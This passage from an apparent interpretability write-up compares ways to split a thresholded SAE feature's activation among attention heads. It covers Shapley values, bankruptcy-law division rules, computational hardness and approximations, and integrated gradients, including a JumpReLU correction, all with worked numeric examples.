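To prove it, take two heads i and j and subtract one formula from the other. For every set S that contains neither head, the terms for S itself and for S with both heads cancel, which leaves

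φ_i − φ_j = Σ_S k_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})]

with positive weights k_S. If c_i is at least as large as c_j, then adding i to S produces a sum at least as large as adding j, so no bracket is negative and neither is φ_i − φ_j.

For A and B in the running example, S can be empty or contain only C, and each case has a weight of 1/2. The brackets are 5 − 2 = 3 and 1 − 0 = 1, so their weighted average is 2, which matches the difference in Shapley values, 25/6 − 13/6. Because the weights always add up to 1 and a ReLU never increases the distance between two sums, two heads' Shapley values are never further apart than their contributions. The threshold can narrow or close the gap between heads, but it cannot reverse their signed order.

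However, rankings by absolute size can change. If C contributed −3.5 instead of −4, DFA would still rank C above B, because 3.5 is more than 3. But the Shapley values would be about 2.17 for B and −2.08 for C, so B would rank higher. This matters to anyone who builds a circuit diagram from the edges with the largest absolute attributions. Someone who only wants to list the heads that push a feature up, strongest first, can use the contributions without calculating Shapley values.

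The threshold function has to be non-decreasing for the shares to follow the order of the heads' contributions. GELU, the smooth function in the neurons that Neo and colleagues studied, dips slightly below zero for moderately negative sums and then rises back towards zero as they become more negative. With no bias, suppose two heads contribute −0.75 and −3. GELU returns about −0.17 for the first alone and almost 0 for the second alone or for both together. The first head's share is then about −0.08 and the second's about +0.08, so the head with the more negative contribution gets the larger share.

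The result also applies to only one token at a time, and researchers usually average over many. In the following example, the bias is −20 and the feature is active on both tokens:

| | Head A | Head B | Head C | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token: contribution | 10 | 0 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| First token: Shapley value | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Second token: contribution | 1 | 2 | 30 | 13 |
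| Second token: Shapley value | 0.5 | 1 | 11.5 | 13 |

Head A has the larger average contribution, 5.5 against 1 for B, but B has the larger average Shapley value, 0.5 against 0.375 for A. This happens because most of A's contribution falls on a token with hardly any activation to share. Averaging can therefore reverse the signed order of the heads even though the order is correct on each token.

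### The same problem in bankruptcy law

If no head suppresses the feature and the bias is negative, the game is already well known in economics. Yamazaki and Matsui (2025) call it a *rectified linear function game* in *On Computing the Shapley Value in Bankruptcy Games* and illustrate it with people who could jointly host an event. Suppose three people would bring in 5, 3 and 1, and the venue costs 4. Any group can host the event and keep its revenue minus the fee, or cancel and earn nothing. This is a ReLU with contributions of 5, 3 and 1 and a bias of −4. All three together earn 5.

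Suppose a bankrupt person owes three creditors 5, 3 and 1 but has only 5 left. *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud* (O'Neill, 1980) began the formal study of such problems. *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (Thomson, 2014) describes how O'Neill turned them into a game in which a group's worth is what remains after everyone outside it has been paid in full, or zero if nothing remains. The creditors owed 5 and 3 therefore have a joint worth of 5 − 1 = 4. The ReLU game gives the same answer, since subtracting the threshold of 4 from their combined claims gives 5 + 3 − 4 = 4.

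This match holds for every group of heads. The contributions are the creditors' claims, the activation is the estate, and the size of the bias is the amount by which the total claims exceed the estate. The feature has to be active when all the heads are present, because otherwise there is no estate to divide.

Under O'Neill's *random arrival rule*, creditors reach the bank in a random order, and the bank pays each one in full until the money runs out. Each creditor's award is their average payment over all possible orders.

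| Order of arrival | Paid to the claim of 5 | Paid to the claim of 3 | Paid to the claim of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 1, 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 5, 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 5, 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

These averages are also the Shapley values of the three heads, because what a head adds to the activation in one order equals what it is paid in the reverse order. Suppose a head joins the sum while a set Q of other heads is still absent. Before it joins, the activation equals what the estate would have left after paying Q and this head. Afterwards, the activation equals what the estate would have left after paying Q alone. The difference is what this head would receive at the bank if Q had arrived first. Every order is the reverse of another, so the two averages are equal.

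When no head suppresses the feature, a head's Shapley value is at most its ablation effect and at least its effect when added alone, because the other heads can only increase its effect by covering more of the bias before it joins. Here the ablation effects are 5, 3 and 1, which total 9, while the effects of adding each head alone are 1, 0 and 0, which total 1. These bounds can fail when a head suppresses the feature. In the example with C and D, each suppressor has a Shapley value of −1.25, but removing it or adding it alone has no effect.

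### One unit of activation at a time

Yamazaki and Matsui also connect bankruptcy games to voting. If the heads' contributions and the bias are whole numbers, the feature's activation grows in units of one, and each unit appears when the contributions reach a particular total. With a bias of −4, the first unit appears at 5, the second at 6, and so on up to 9. Each unit is like a vote that passes once it has enough support. In each ordering of the heads, the credit for a unit goes to the head that brings the sum up to the required total. The average of this credit over all orderings is called the *Shapley–Shubik index* in voting theory.

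| Unit of activation | Total needed | Contribution of 5 | Contribution of 3 | Contribution of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Third | 7 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Fourth | 8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Fifth | 9 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Sum | | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The largest head gets all the credit for the first unit because the other two sum to only 4. The smallest head gets no credit for the third and fourth units because it never determines whether the sum reaches 7 or 8. The fifth unit requires all three heads, so they share the credit equally, even though one contributes five times as much as another.

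The shares also depend on the bias. Making the bias more negative by 1 raises every required total by 1, which removes the first row of the table and leaves the other totals unchanged. At −8 only the last row remains, and the three heads get 1/3 each. Whenever a feature is active only because every head is present, the Shapley value gives all the heads equal credit. That is reasonable if the question is which heads the activation needed, but it doesn't show how much each head added.

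A slightly negative bias has the opposite effect. If it is −0.6, the three heads get 4.8, 2.8 and 0.8. Whichever head joins first loses 0.6 to the bias, so each loses 0.2 on average. Between these extremes, the Shapley values are exactly proportional to the contributions at one point. Yamazaki and Matsui prove that when the estate is half of the total claims, every creditor receives half of what they are owed. Here the halfway point is a bias of −4.5, where the heads get 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5.

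### Other ways to divide the estate

The order result also agrees with a requirement from the bankruptcy literature. Thomson lists *order preservation*, credited to Aumann and Maschler (1985), which requires that a claimant with a larger claim receive at least as large an award and bear at least as large a loss. The Shapley value meets both parts with a ReLU. In the example, the awards are 3, 1.5 and 0.5 and the losses are 2, 1.5 and 0.5. The proof above extends the result to heads with negative contributions, which have no counterpart in Thomson's model because its claims cannot be negative.

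Several other rules for dividing an estate preserve order. The *proportional rule* pays every creditor the same fraction of their claim. The *constrained equal awards rule* pays everyone the same amount, except that nobody receives more than they are owed. Thomson also credits Aumann and Maschler with the *Talmud rule* and with proving that it gives the *nucleolus* of O'Neill's game. The nucleolus is the division that minimizes the largest complaint of any group, where a group's complaint is what it could get by itself minus what it receives.

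| Rule | Shares when the bias is −4 | Shares when the bias is −6 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value (random arrival) | 3, 1.5, 0.5 | 1.33, 1.33, 0.33 |
| Talmud rule (nucleolus) | 3, 1.5, 0.5 | 1.25, 1.25, 0.5 |
| Proportional rule | 2.78, 1.67, 0.56 | 1.67, 1, 0.33 |
| Constrained equal awards rule | 2, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

All four rules assign credits that add up to the whole activation, so the case for the Shapley value depends on further axioms.

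The proportional rule, probably the most tempting alternative, rescales the DFA figures so that they add up to the activation. In the running example, it multiplies 6, 3 and −4 by 4/5 to get 4.8, 2.4 and −3.2. The method becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If the bias were 1 and the heads contributed 6, 3 and −8.9, the contributions would total only 0.1 and the activation would be 1.1. Rescaling would then multiply each contribution by 11 and give head A a share of 66. With a ReLU, A's Shapley value could never exceed 6.

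## Can Shapley values be computed for every head and feature?

The Shapley value of a head depends on the feature's activation for every set of heads, and each extra head doubles the number of sets. There are 8 sets for three heads, 4,096 for the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 Small, and about 4.3 billion for a layer with 32 heads. Whether this is too many depends on how much compute it takes to find the activation for one set.

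### The price of one set of heads

If the heads' outputs stay fixed at the values they took on the text, evaluating each set of heads takes about one addition. We can order the sets so that each differs from the one before by a single head, add or subtract that head's contribution, and apply the threshold. With fewer than 20 features active on an average token, as in many of the GPT-2 Small SAEs, the calculation for 12 heads takes at most about 80,000 additions per token, while running GPT-2 Small takes over 100 million multiplications.

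For 32 heads, a processor that does a billion additions per second needs about four seconds for one feature on one token. Covering 10 million tokens, as Kissane and colleagues did for the "board" feature, would take more than a year. The computation is infeasible for a transcoder in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, because all 144 heads have added to the residual stream it reads, and they form about 2 × 10⁴³ sets.

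If a head also affects a feature by changing what later heads do, fixed outputs are not enough, and each set of heads requires a new run of the model. With 12 heads, this takes 4,096 runs per text, although each run gives the activations of all the features at once. Ancona and colleagues computed exact Shapley values for a small network with 18 inputs, which took 262,144 runs for each of 100 examples. They put the practical limit at 20 to 25 players.

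### Why a fast exact method is unlikely

*On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts* (Deng and Papadimitriou, 1994) proves that computing the Shapley value is #P-complete in weighted majority games, where a set of players wins if it holds more than half of the total weight. A #P-complete problem is as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows a fast method for any #P-complete problem, and a fast method for one could be adapted to all the others.

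The proof turns a counting puzzle into a game. For example, how many groups of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up to exactly 5, half of their total? Give four players these numbers as weights, and add a fifth player with weight 1. The weights now total 11, so a set needs 6 to win. The fifth player turns a losing set into a winning one only if the others in it total exactly 5, which happens for {1, 4} and {2, 3}. Each of these sets has a weight of 1/30 in the Shapley formula, so the fifth player's value is 2/30. Anyone who could compute this value without listing the sets would also have counted the puzzle's solutions. (The proof uses puzzles whose solutions all have the same size, so that they all get the same weight.)

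The result carries over to ReLU sums. When z is a whole number, ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) is 1 if z is at least 1 and 0 otherwise, so the difference between two ReLUs acts like a vote. Shapley values subtract in the same way. In the example, subtracting the values for a ReLU with a bias of −6 from those for a ReLU with a bias of −5 would give the values in the voting game. A fast method for every ReLU sum would therefore give a fast method for every voting game.

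*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion about SHAP, a popular family of attribution methods based on Shapley values. SHAP averages over the values that an absent input might take. The paper proves that when the inputs are independent, computing the scores is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. One direction follows because the scores add up to the output minus the average output, so computing them also gives the average. The scores are therefore easy to compute for linear regression, but #P-hard for logistic regression, which passes the same kind of sum through a smooth threshold. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves hardness results for two kinds of neural network even when absent inputs take a single fixed value, as absent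 heads do here.

Shapley values are hard to compute partly because a player's value can depend on exactly which totals the others can reach. *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games* gives a family of examples. If three players have weights of 10, 10 and 1 and a set needs 11 to win, any two of them win, so all three have equal power. If another player of weight 10 is added and a set needs 16 to win, the player with weight 1 never makes a difference.

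### Rounding the contributions to a grid

The hardness results concern the worst case, which requires contributions with many digits. If we round the contributions to a grid, many sets have the same sum and we can count them together. Suppose a fourth head, D, contributed −1 to the example feature. The sets {A, C} and {B, D} would then each have two heads, a sum of 2 and, after the bias, an activation of 1.

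The technique for doing this systematically is *dynamic programming*. It uses a table in which N[s, t] is the number of sets with s heads and a sum of t. The table starts with only the empty set. Each new head, with contribution c, updates every entry:

new N[s, t] = N[s, t] + N[s − 1, t − c]

The first term counts the sets without the new head, and the second counts the sets with it. If 32 heads have whole-number contributions between −10 and 10, there are at most 321 possible sums and 33 set sizes, so the table has at most about 10,600 entries, far fewer than the 4.3 billion possible sets. If contributions are rounded to the nearest 0.01 instead, the table has about a million entries for 32 heads and about 21 million for 144. The larger table is manageable for a few features but not for thousands.

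Computing one head's Shapley value requires a table of the sets without that head. In *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression*, Lyu and Peng (2026) compute Shapley values for training examples that share the credit for a prediction. They build one table that includes every example and remove each one by reversing the update that added it, which avoids building a new table for each example. When each prediction used the five nearest examples, their algorithm handled 100,000 training examples in 8.5 seconds.

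The error from rounding is easy to bound for a ReLU. With 32 heads and a grid of 0.01, rounding moves the sum of any set by at most 0.16, and no Shapley value can move by more than that. This bound doesn't hold for a JumpReLU, because a tiny change can push a sum across the threshold. The grid must also be reasonably fine. Lyu and Peng found that rounding their weights to only 8 levels changed the ranking of the training examples.

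This is consistent with the hardness results, because each extra decimal digit makes the table about ten times larger, and the method would still be impractical for contributions with many digits. But no sensible conclusion about an attention head depends on the tenth digit of its contribution.

### Sampling random orders

A simpler method is to draw some orders at random, add the heads one at a time in each order, and average each head's changes. The estimates are correct on average, and their typical error is the standard deviation of a head's changes divided by the square root of the number of orders. Head A's changes in the six orders of the running example have a standard deviation of 1.57, so with 100 random orders the typical error is about 0.16. Reducing the error tenfold, to about 0.016, takes 100 times as many orders.

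The changes in each order add up to the right total, so the estimates do too. With a ReLU, adding a head changes the activation by an amount between 0 and the head's contribution, so the standard deviation of that change is at most half the size of the contribution. Averaging over 2,500 random orders therefore reduces the typical error to 1% of the contribution or less, however many heads there are. For 144 heads with fixed outputs, that takes only 360,000 additions.

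However, a head's Shapley value may be much smaller than its contribution. Suppose ten heads contribute 1 each and the bias is −9. The activation is 1, and whichever head joins last gets credit for all of it, so each head's Shapley value is 0.1. In 100 random orders, a head will come last about 10 times, give or take 3, so the estimates would typically fall between about 0.07 and 0.13. A researcher might then rank ten identical heads based on sampling noise.

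Lyu and Peng measured this problem on real data by giving sampling the same computing time as their exact algorithm. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement with the exact ranking was 0.93 for 150 training examples but only 0.34 for 100,000. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads are close in number to the 150 examples, although the game is different. Sampling also becomes slow if each order requires running the model again. Ancona and colleagues needed about 6 million runs, or four hours, to get reliable values for the pixels of 50 small images.

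### Replacing the sets with a normal distribution

Ancona and colleagues avoid both listing and sampling the sets. For each head and each size k, they ask what a random set of k other heads would add up to, and they treat the answer as a normal distribution. If there are m other heads, whose contributions have mean μ and variance σ², the sum has

mean = b + kμ

variance = kσ²(m − k)/(m − 1)

The variance is zero when k = m because only one set has all the other heads. A standard formula gives the average output of a ReLU when its input has mean M and standard deviation s:

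average output = M Φ(M/s) + s φ(M/s)

Here φ is the standard normal density, and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. We apply this formula with and without the head, take the difference, and average over all sizes.

For head A and k = 1, the other head is either B or C, so the sum without A is 2 or −5, with a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 3.5. The formula gives an average activation of 0.77 without A and 4.66 with it, so it estimates that A adds 3.89, whereas the true figure is 3.5. The results for k = 0 and k = 2 are exact, and A's final value is 4.30, compared with a Shapley value of 4.17. B gets 2.28 and C gets −2.37. The three values total 4.21 instead of 4, a small error given that the formula used a normal distribution to approximate only two possible sums.

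The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of heads. For 144 heads there are 20,736 combinations of head and size, and each uses the formula twice. In a deeper network, the method passes means and variances from layer to layer, which adds further approximations. In the test with 18 inputs, the method came closer to the exact values than the other fast methods, and sampling needed significantly more runs to be more accurate.

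Li and Cui go further and use one normal distribution for all the sets at once:

φ_i ≈ Φ((μ + b)/σ) × (c_i + b/n)

Here μ is half the sum of the contributions, and σ² is one sixth of the sum of their squares plus one twelfth of the square of their sum. These are the mean and variance of a random set's total contribution when every set size from 0 to n is equally likely. The first factor estimates how often such a set activates the feature. The second is the head's contribution plus an equal share of the bias.

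In the running example, μ is 2.5 and σ is 3.5, so the first factor is Φ(1.5/3.5) ≈ 0.666. The heads get 3.77, 1.78 and −2.89, which add up to 2.66 instead of 4. Three heads are too few for a normal approximation, but adding more would not eliminate the shortfall. The shares always add up to the first factor times the pre-activation, which is less than the activation whenever the feature is active. Even with a very large number of equal heads and no bias, the shares would miss about 4% of the activation.

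Dividing by the first factor would correct the total, but it would leave only c_i + b/n, which is DFA with the bias split equally. The equal split can also give negative credit to a head that supports the feature. For example, with contributions of 5, 3 and 1 and a bias of −8, each Shapley value is 1/3, but the undivided formula gives 0.38, 0.05 and −0.27.

### Treating many heads as a few players

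Another way to save work is to reduce the number of players. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which passes credit backwards through a network one layer at a time. One of its rules, *RevealCancel*, groups all the positive contributions into one player and all the negative ones into another. It computes the Shapley values of these two players and divides each value among the player's members in proportion to their contributions.

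In the running example, the positive player contributes 9 and the negative player −4. The positive player raises the activation by 8 if it joins first and by 4 if it joins second, so its credit is the average, 6. The negative player changes the activation by 0 if it joins first and by −4 if it joins second, so its credit is −2. Head A then receives 6/9 of the positive player's credit and B receives 3/9, which gives 4, 2 and −2 for the three heads. These credits sum to the feature's activation of 4, and the rule needs only four activations however many heads there are.

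*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) describes this as one case of a *k-partition approximation*. The approximation splits the inputs into K groups, computes exact Shapley values for the groups, and divides each group's value proportionally among its members. One group gives DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, and two groups split by sign give RevealCancel. If every head has its own group, the result is the exact Shapley value. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of groups, not the number of heads.

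| Method | Active example: A, B, C | Total | Inactive variant: A, B, C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 4.17, 2.17, −2.33 | 4 | 2.67, 1.17, −3.83 | 0 |
| One group (Rescale) | 4.8, 2.4, −3.2 | 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Two groups (RevealCancel) | 4, 2, −2 | 4 | 2.67, 1.33, −4 | 0 |
| One normal distribution per size | 4.30, 2.28, −2.37 | 4.21 | 2.54, 1.11, −3.83 | −0.18 |
| Li and Cui's formula | 3.77, 1.78, −2.89 | 2.66 | 2.34, 1.10, −3.86 | −0.41 |

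RevealCancel does well here partly because it puts the heads that suppress the feature and the heads that support it in separate groups. If no head suppresses the feature, there is only one group, and RevealCancel becomes the proportional rule from bankruptcy law. It therefore does not give the Shapley values of 3, 1.5 and 0.5 when the contributions are 5, 3 and 1 and the bias is −4.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, tried splitting the inputs at their mean instead of at zero. Here, that would put the head contributing 5 in one group and the remaining two heads in another, which happens to give exactly 3, 1.5 and 0.5. They tested the change on a ReLU with four random inputs and a bias of 100, and the results were modestly closer to the exact values than those from the original RevealCancel rule and much closer than those from Rescale.

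A closer approximation to the Shapley value is not always what a researcher wants. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that input below a threshold may be noise, in which case every input should get zero credit. Rescale gives zero credit here, but RevealCancel may not. In a network trained to find short patterns in DNA, they got cleaner results by using Rescale in the early layers, which detect the patterns, and RevealCancel only in a later layer that combines them. For an inactive feature, the choice depends on whether the researcher thinks the heads' opposing contributions are meaningful or just noise.

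Heads can be grouped in ways other than by the sign of their contributions alone. For a feature that receives contributions from 144 heads, a researcher could treat the ten heads with the largest contributions as separate players and group the rest into two players by sign. That makes 12 players and 4,096 sets, the same as for one layer of GPT-2 Small.

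## How does a path integral divide a thresholded sum?

While the Shapley value switches each head fully on or off, *integrated gradients* (IG) turns all the heads up together from zero to full strength and averages the output's gradient along the way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) to fix a fault in plain gradients. They give the example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so multiplying the input by the gradient gives x no credit, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. IG instead averages the gradient over the whole move, which gives 0.5 because the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Multiplying 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives x a credit of 1, which is the full change in the output.

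### The average slope along a straight line

For a function F with input x and baseline x′, the definition is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α measures progress along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Economists call this path-integral approach the *Aumann–Shapley* method and use it to divide the cost of a shared project.

For a single feature, the inputs are the heads' contributions and the baseline is zero. Let S now stand for the total contribution, c_1 + … + c_n, instead of a set of heads. At progress α the pre-activation is b + αS. A small increase in any head's contribution raises the pre-activation by the same amount, so the derivative is σ′(b + αS) for every head. The integral of this slope is the total change in σ divided by S, which gives

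IG_i = c_i × [σ(b + S) − σ(b)] / S

The fraction is the average slope of the threshold function between the two ends of the line. In the running example, S is 5 and the pre-activation moves from −1 to 4, crossing zero a fifth of the way along. The ReLU's slope is 0 before that point and 1 after it, so the average is 0.8, and the heads get 4.8, 2.4 and −3.2. These add up to 4, the output minus the output at the baseline, because summing the formula over the heads cancels S.

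When S is 0, the formula would divide by zero, but the integral can be evaluated directly. The pre-activation stays at b along the whole line, so each head gets c_i × σ′(b). In the inactive variant, 6 + 3 − 9 = 0, so the pre-activation stays at −1 and every head gets 0. If the bias were 1 instead, the heads would get 6, 3 and −9, which also total 0.

The only problematic bias is exactly 0, where a ReLU has no single slope. If C were −8.99, the line would run just above zero and the heads would get credit for their full contributions, but at −9.01 it would run just below zero and they would get no credit.

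Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral for a deep network by calling the network 20 to 300 times. For a single threshold, the integral can be computed exactly with one multiplication per head and two evaluations of σ, whether there are 3 heads or 144.

### One factor for every head

IG therefore multiplies every head's contribution by the same number. A still gets twice as much as B, and C still counts against the feature. On a single token, IG adds no information about the relative importance of two heads beyond what DFA already provides.

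IG also keeps heads in the order of their contributions when they are ranked by absolute size, while the Shapley value may not. If C contributes −3.5, the Shapley values put B ahead of C, but IG gives B 2.45 and C −2.86, which keeps C ahead. The two methods agree on signed rankings. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) proves that IG and the Shapley value rank inputs in the same order for any differentiable, strictly increasing function of a sum. A ReLU is flat below zero, so it can produce ties but cannot reverse the order.

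If the bias is negative and the feature is active, the common factor is z / (z + |b|). This spreads the bias across the heads in proportion to their contributions, so A's share falls by 1.2, B's falls by 0.6, and C's negative share moves 0.8 closer to zero. If the bias is zero or positive and the feature is active, the factor is 1 and IG equals DFA.

In the running example, IG gives the same shares as the proportional rule of bankruptcy law, but it avoids the instability that led the proportional rule to give head A a share of 66 when the contributions nearly cancelled. In that case the bias alone produces an output of 1, so IG divides only the rise from 1 to 1.1. It multiplies each contribution by the ReLU's average slope along the path, which is 1 here, so A gets 6. This slope always lies between 0 and 1, so no head's share can be larger in magnitude than its contribution.

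IG shares a weakness with the gradient methods it was meant to replace. When the bias is negative and the feature is off, the pre-activation is below zero at both ends of the line and therefore everywhere between them. The gradient is zero along the whole line, so every head gets 0, however strongly C suppressed the feature. Averaging helped with 1 − ReLU(1 − x) because the gradient was nonzero at the start of that line.

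| C's contribution | Activation | IG factor | IG: A, B, C | Shapley value: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4 | 0.8 | 4.8, 2.4, −3.2 | 4.17, 2.17, −2.33 |
| −7.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 2, 1, −2.5 | 2.83, 1.33, −3.67 |
| −9 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 2.67, 1.17, −3.83 |

At least the IG shares fade out smoothly as the feature switches off, unlike those from gradient times contribution.

### The same answer from DeepLIFT

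The factor of 0.8 has a precedent in DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, which multiplies each contribution by the change in a neuron's output divided by the change in its pre-activation, both measured from the baseline. For one threshold, this ratio is the same as the fraction in the IG formula. The two methods also match when S is 0, because Shrikumar and colleagues then use the derivative at the baseline in Rescale. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) and *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) prove the equality for a single layer.

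Shrikumar and colleagues wanted to avoid sudden jumps in credit. Their example is a ReLU with one input and a bias of −10. When the input is 10.1, the output is 0.1, but gradient times input assigns 10.1 to the input and −10 to the bias. When the input is just below 10, it assigns 0 to both. Rescale gives the input 0.1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and never gives the bias any credit.

The equality can fail once a network combines several thresholds. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* gives the counterexample ReLU(x_1 − 1) × ReLU(x_2). With inputs of 2 and 1, the output is 1. IG assigns the inputs 0.75 and 0.25, while Rescale assigns 1 to each, so its attributions sum to twice the output. Rescale replaces each threshold's slope with its own average, and the product of averages generally differs from the average of the product.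 In most of the paper's experiments, which did not involve such products, Rescale still approximated IG well.

### Why the factor matters across tokens

A common factor makes no difference to a ranking on one token, but researchers usually combine many tokens, and each has its own factor. The two-token example from the discussion of Shapley values, with a bias of −20, shows the effect:

| | Factor | Head A | Head B | Head C | Total |
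|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token: contribution | | 10 | 0 | 10.5 | 20.5 |
| First token: IG | 0.024 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.5 |
| Second token: contribution | | 1 | 2 | 30 | 33 |
| Second token: IG | 0.394 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 11.82 | 13 |

A has a higher average contribution than B (5.5 to 1), but B has a higher average IG (0.39 to 0.32) because the first token's factor is so small. The Shapley value gives the same reversal. Adding up squared scores, as Kissane and colleagues did with DFA, would also square the factor and further reduce the first token's influence.

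In the table, A also gets a smaller score on the first token than on the second, even though it contributes ten times as much on the first. Shrikumar and colleagues warn about a similar effect with the sigmoid, a smooth function that levels off at 1. If two inputs contribute 50 and 0, Rescale gives the first a score of about 0.5, but if both contribute 100, each gets about 0.25. They therefore prefer to attribute the input to a final sigmoid instead of its output, which for a feature would mean going back to DFA.

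Their argument is weaker for a ReLU. A sigmoid's output barely changes between 50 and 200, so scores based on it hide a real difference in the evidence. A ReLU does not level off at the top, and the factor approaches 1 as the activation grows. IG gives less weight to weakly active tokens, on which the feature passes little to the rest of the model. This makes sense for dividing the feature's total activation over a dataset among the heads, but averaging the contributions directly is better for studying what the heads write into the sum.

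### The jump that automatic differentiation misses

IG needs more care with a JumpReLU because the gradients that software computes leave out the jump at the threshold. With θ at 1.5, the line from −1 to 4 crosses the threshold halfway along. The computed slope is 0 on the first half and 1 on the second, so IG multiplies every contribution by 0.5. The heads get 3, 1.5 and −2, which add up to 2.5, while the activation is 4. The missing 1.5 is θ, the height of the jump.

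The JumpReLU code that Rajamanoharan and colleagues give multiplies the gradient passed back to the pre-activation by 1 above the threshold θ and by 0 below it. The true derivative also has an infinitely narrow, infinitely tall spike at θ, known as a Dirac delta. The researchers approximate this spike when they train θ, but leave it out of the gradient for the pre-activation.

The gap is the same with ten integration steps or ten thousand. Sundararajan and colleagues' proof that IG's attributions add up correctly covers only functions that are continuous everywhere. A ReLU qualifies because it is continuous, even at its corner at zero.

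The loss is worst on weak activations. A feature with a θ of 1.5 and an activation of 1.6 would have only 0.1 left to divide among the heads. Each feature of a JumpReLU SAE also has its own θ, so uncorrected scores are not comparable between features. If two features have an activation of 4, but one has a θ of 1.5 and the other a θ of 3, their scores will add up to 2.5 and 1. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that a higher θ, which means a bigger jump, can also make guaranteed bounds on how SAEs behave too loose.

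To see which heads should get the missing 1.5, we can replace the jump with a steep ramp, where the output climbs from 0 to 1.5 while the pre-activation covers a short distance w just below the threshold. The ramp's slope is 1.5/w. The whole line covers a distance of 5, so the ramp takes up w/5 of it and adds (1.5/w) × (w/5) = 0.3 to the average slope. The width cancels out, so this contribution stays the same as the ramp approaches a jump.

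| | Head A | Head B | Head C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic differentiation | 3 | 1.5 | −2 | 2.5 |
| Share of the jump | 1.8 | 0.9 | −1.2 | 1.5 |
| Corrected IG | 4.8 | 2.4 | −3.2 | 4 |

The path integral divides the jump among the heads in proportion to their contributions, as it does the rest of the output. The corrected figures match those for an ordinary ReLU because the two functions have the same output at each end of the line. The Shapley value does depend on θ here, and it gives A less credit and B more with this JumpReLU than with a ReLU.

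The closed formula uses only the outputs at the two ends, so it already includes the jump, and nobody has to build the ramp in practice.

### Jumps that belong to a single input

Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, also extended IG to functions with jumps. They wanted to explain loan decisions made with lenders' models, which often include decision trees. A tree might add 1.5 points to a score once an applicant's income passes a certain level. Because this boundary depends on income alone, the method gives income all the credit for the jump, whichever path crosses the boundary. If the path crosses the boundaries of several inputs at the same point, the method divides the credit with a Shapley calculation over the regions that meet there.

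A feature's threshold is different because it applies to a sum. In the running example, the jump comes when the three contributions total 2.5. A has to exceed 3.5 to switch the feature on when B and C are at full strength, but only 2.5 when they are absent. When only B is present, the feature is on without A. The level of A at which the jump happens therefore depends on B and C, so there is no reason to attribute the jump to A.

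Merrill and colleagues state that their proof does not cover slanted boundaries like this one. They informally suggest assigning credit along the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Here that direction is (1, 1, 1), so following the suggestion literally would give each head 0.5 of the jump, including C, even though C pushed the sum away from the threshold. The ramp calculation avoids this by also multiplying by how far each head moved.

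They also point out that many sequences of continuous functions approach the same jump, and that these can divide the credit differently. The ramp above is one natural choice for an SAE, because its height depends only on the pre-activation, as the JumpReLU's output does.

### Other routes from the baseline to the input

The straight line is only one way to get from no heads to all of them. For any smooth path γ between the same two points, the credit for input i is

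∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (γ(α)) × γ_i′(α) dα

where γ_i′(α) is the speed at which input i is changing. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the consequence: the endpoints fix the total credit, but its division among the inputs depends on the path.

Suppose that A rises from 0 to 6 while B and C stay at zero, then B rises to 3, and finally C falls to −4. Only A moves on the first stretch, so A gets the whole change in the feature's activation, 5. B then gets 3 and C gets −4. These credits are the first row of the table of joining orders used to calculate the Shapley value. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020) point out in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* that, in general, the Shapley value is the average of the credits over all n! paths of this kind.

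With three heads, the eight sets of heads correspond to the corners of a box. The Shapley paths run along its edges, and the IG path is a straight line through the middle. In the inactive variant, the activation on the edge path for the order A, B, C reaches 8 before C brings it down to 0, while the feature never activates on the straight line. The Shapley value therefore gives C negative credit for suppressing the feature, and IG gives it none.

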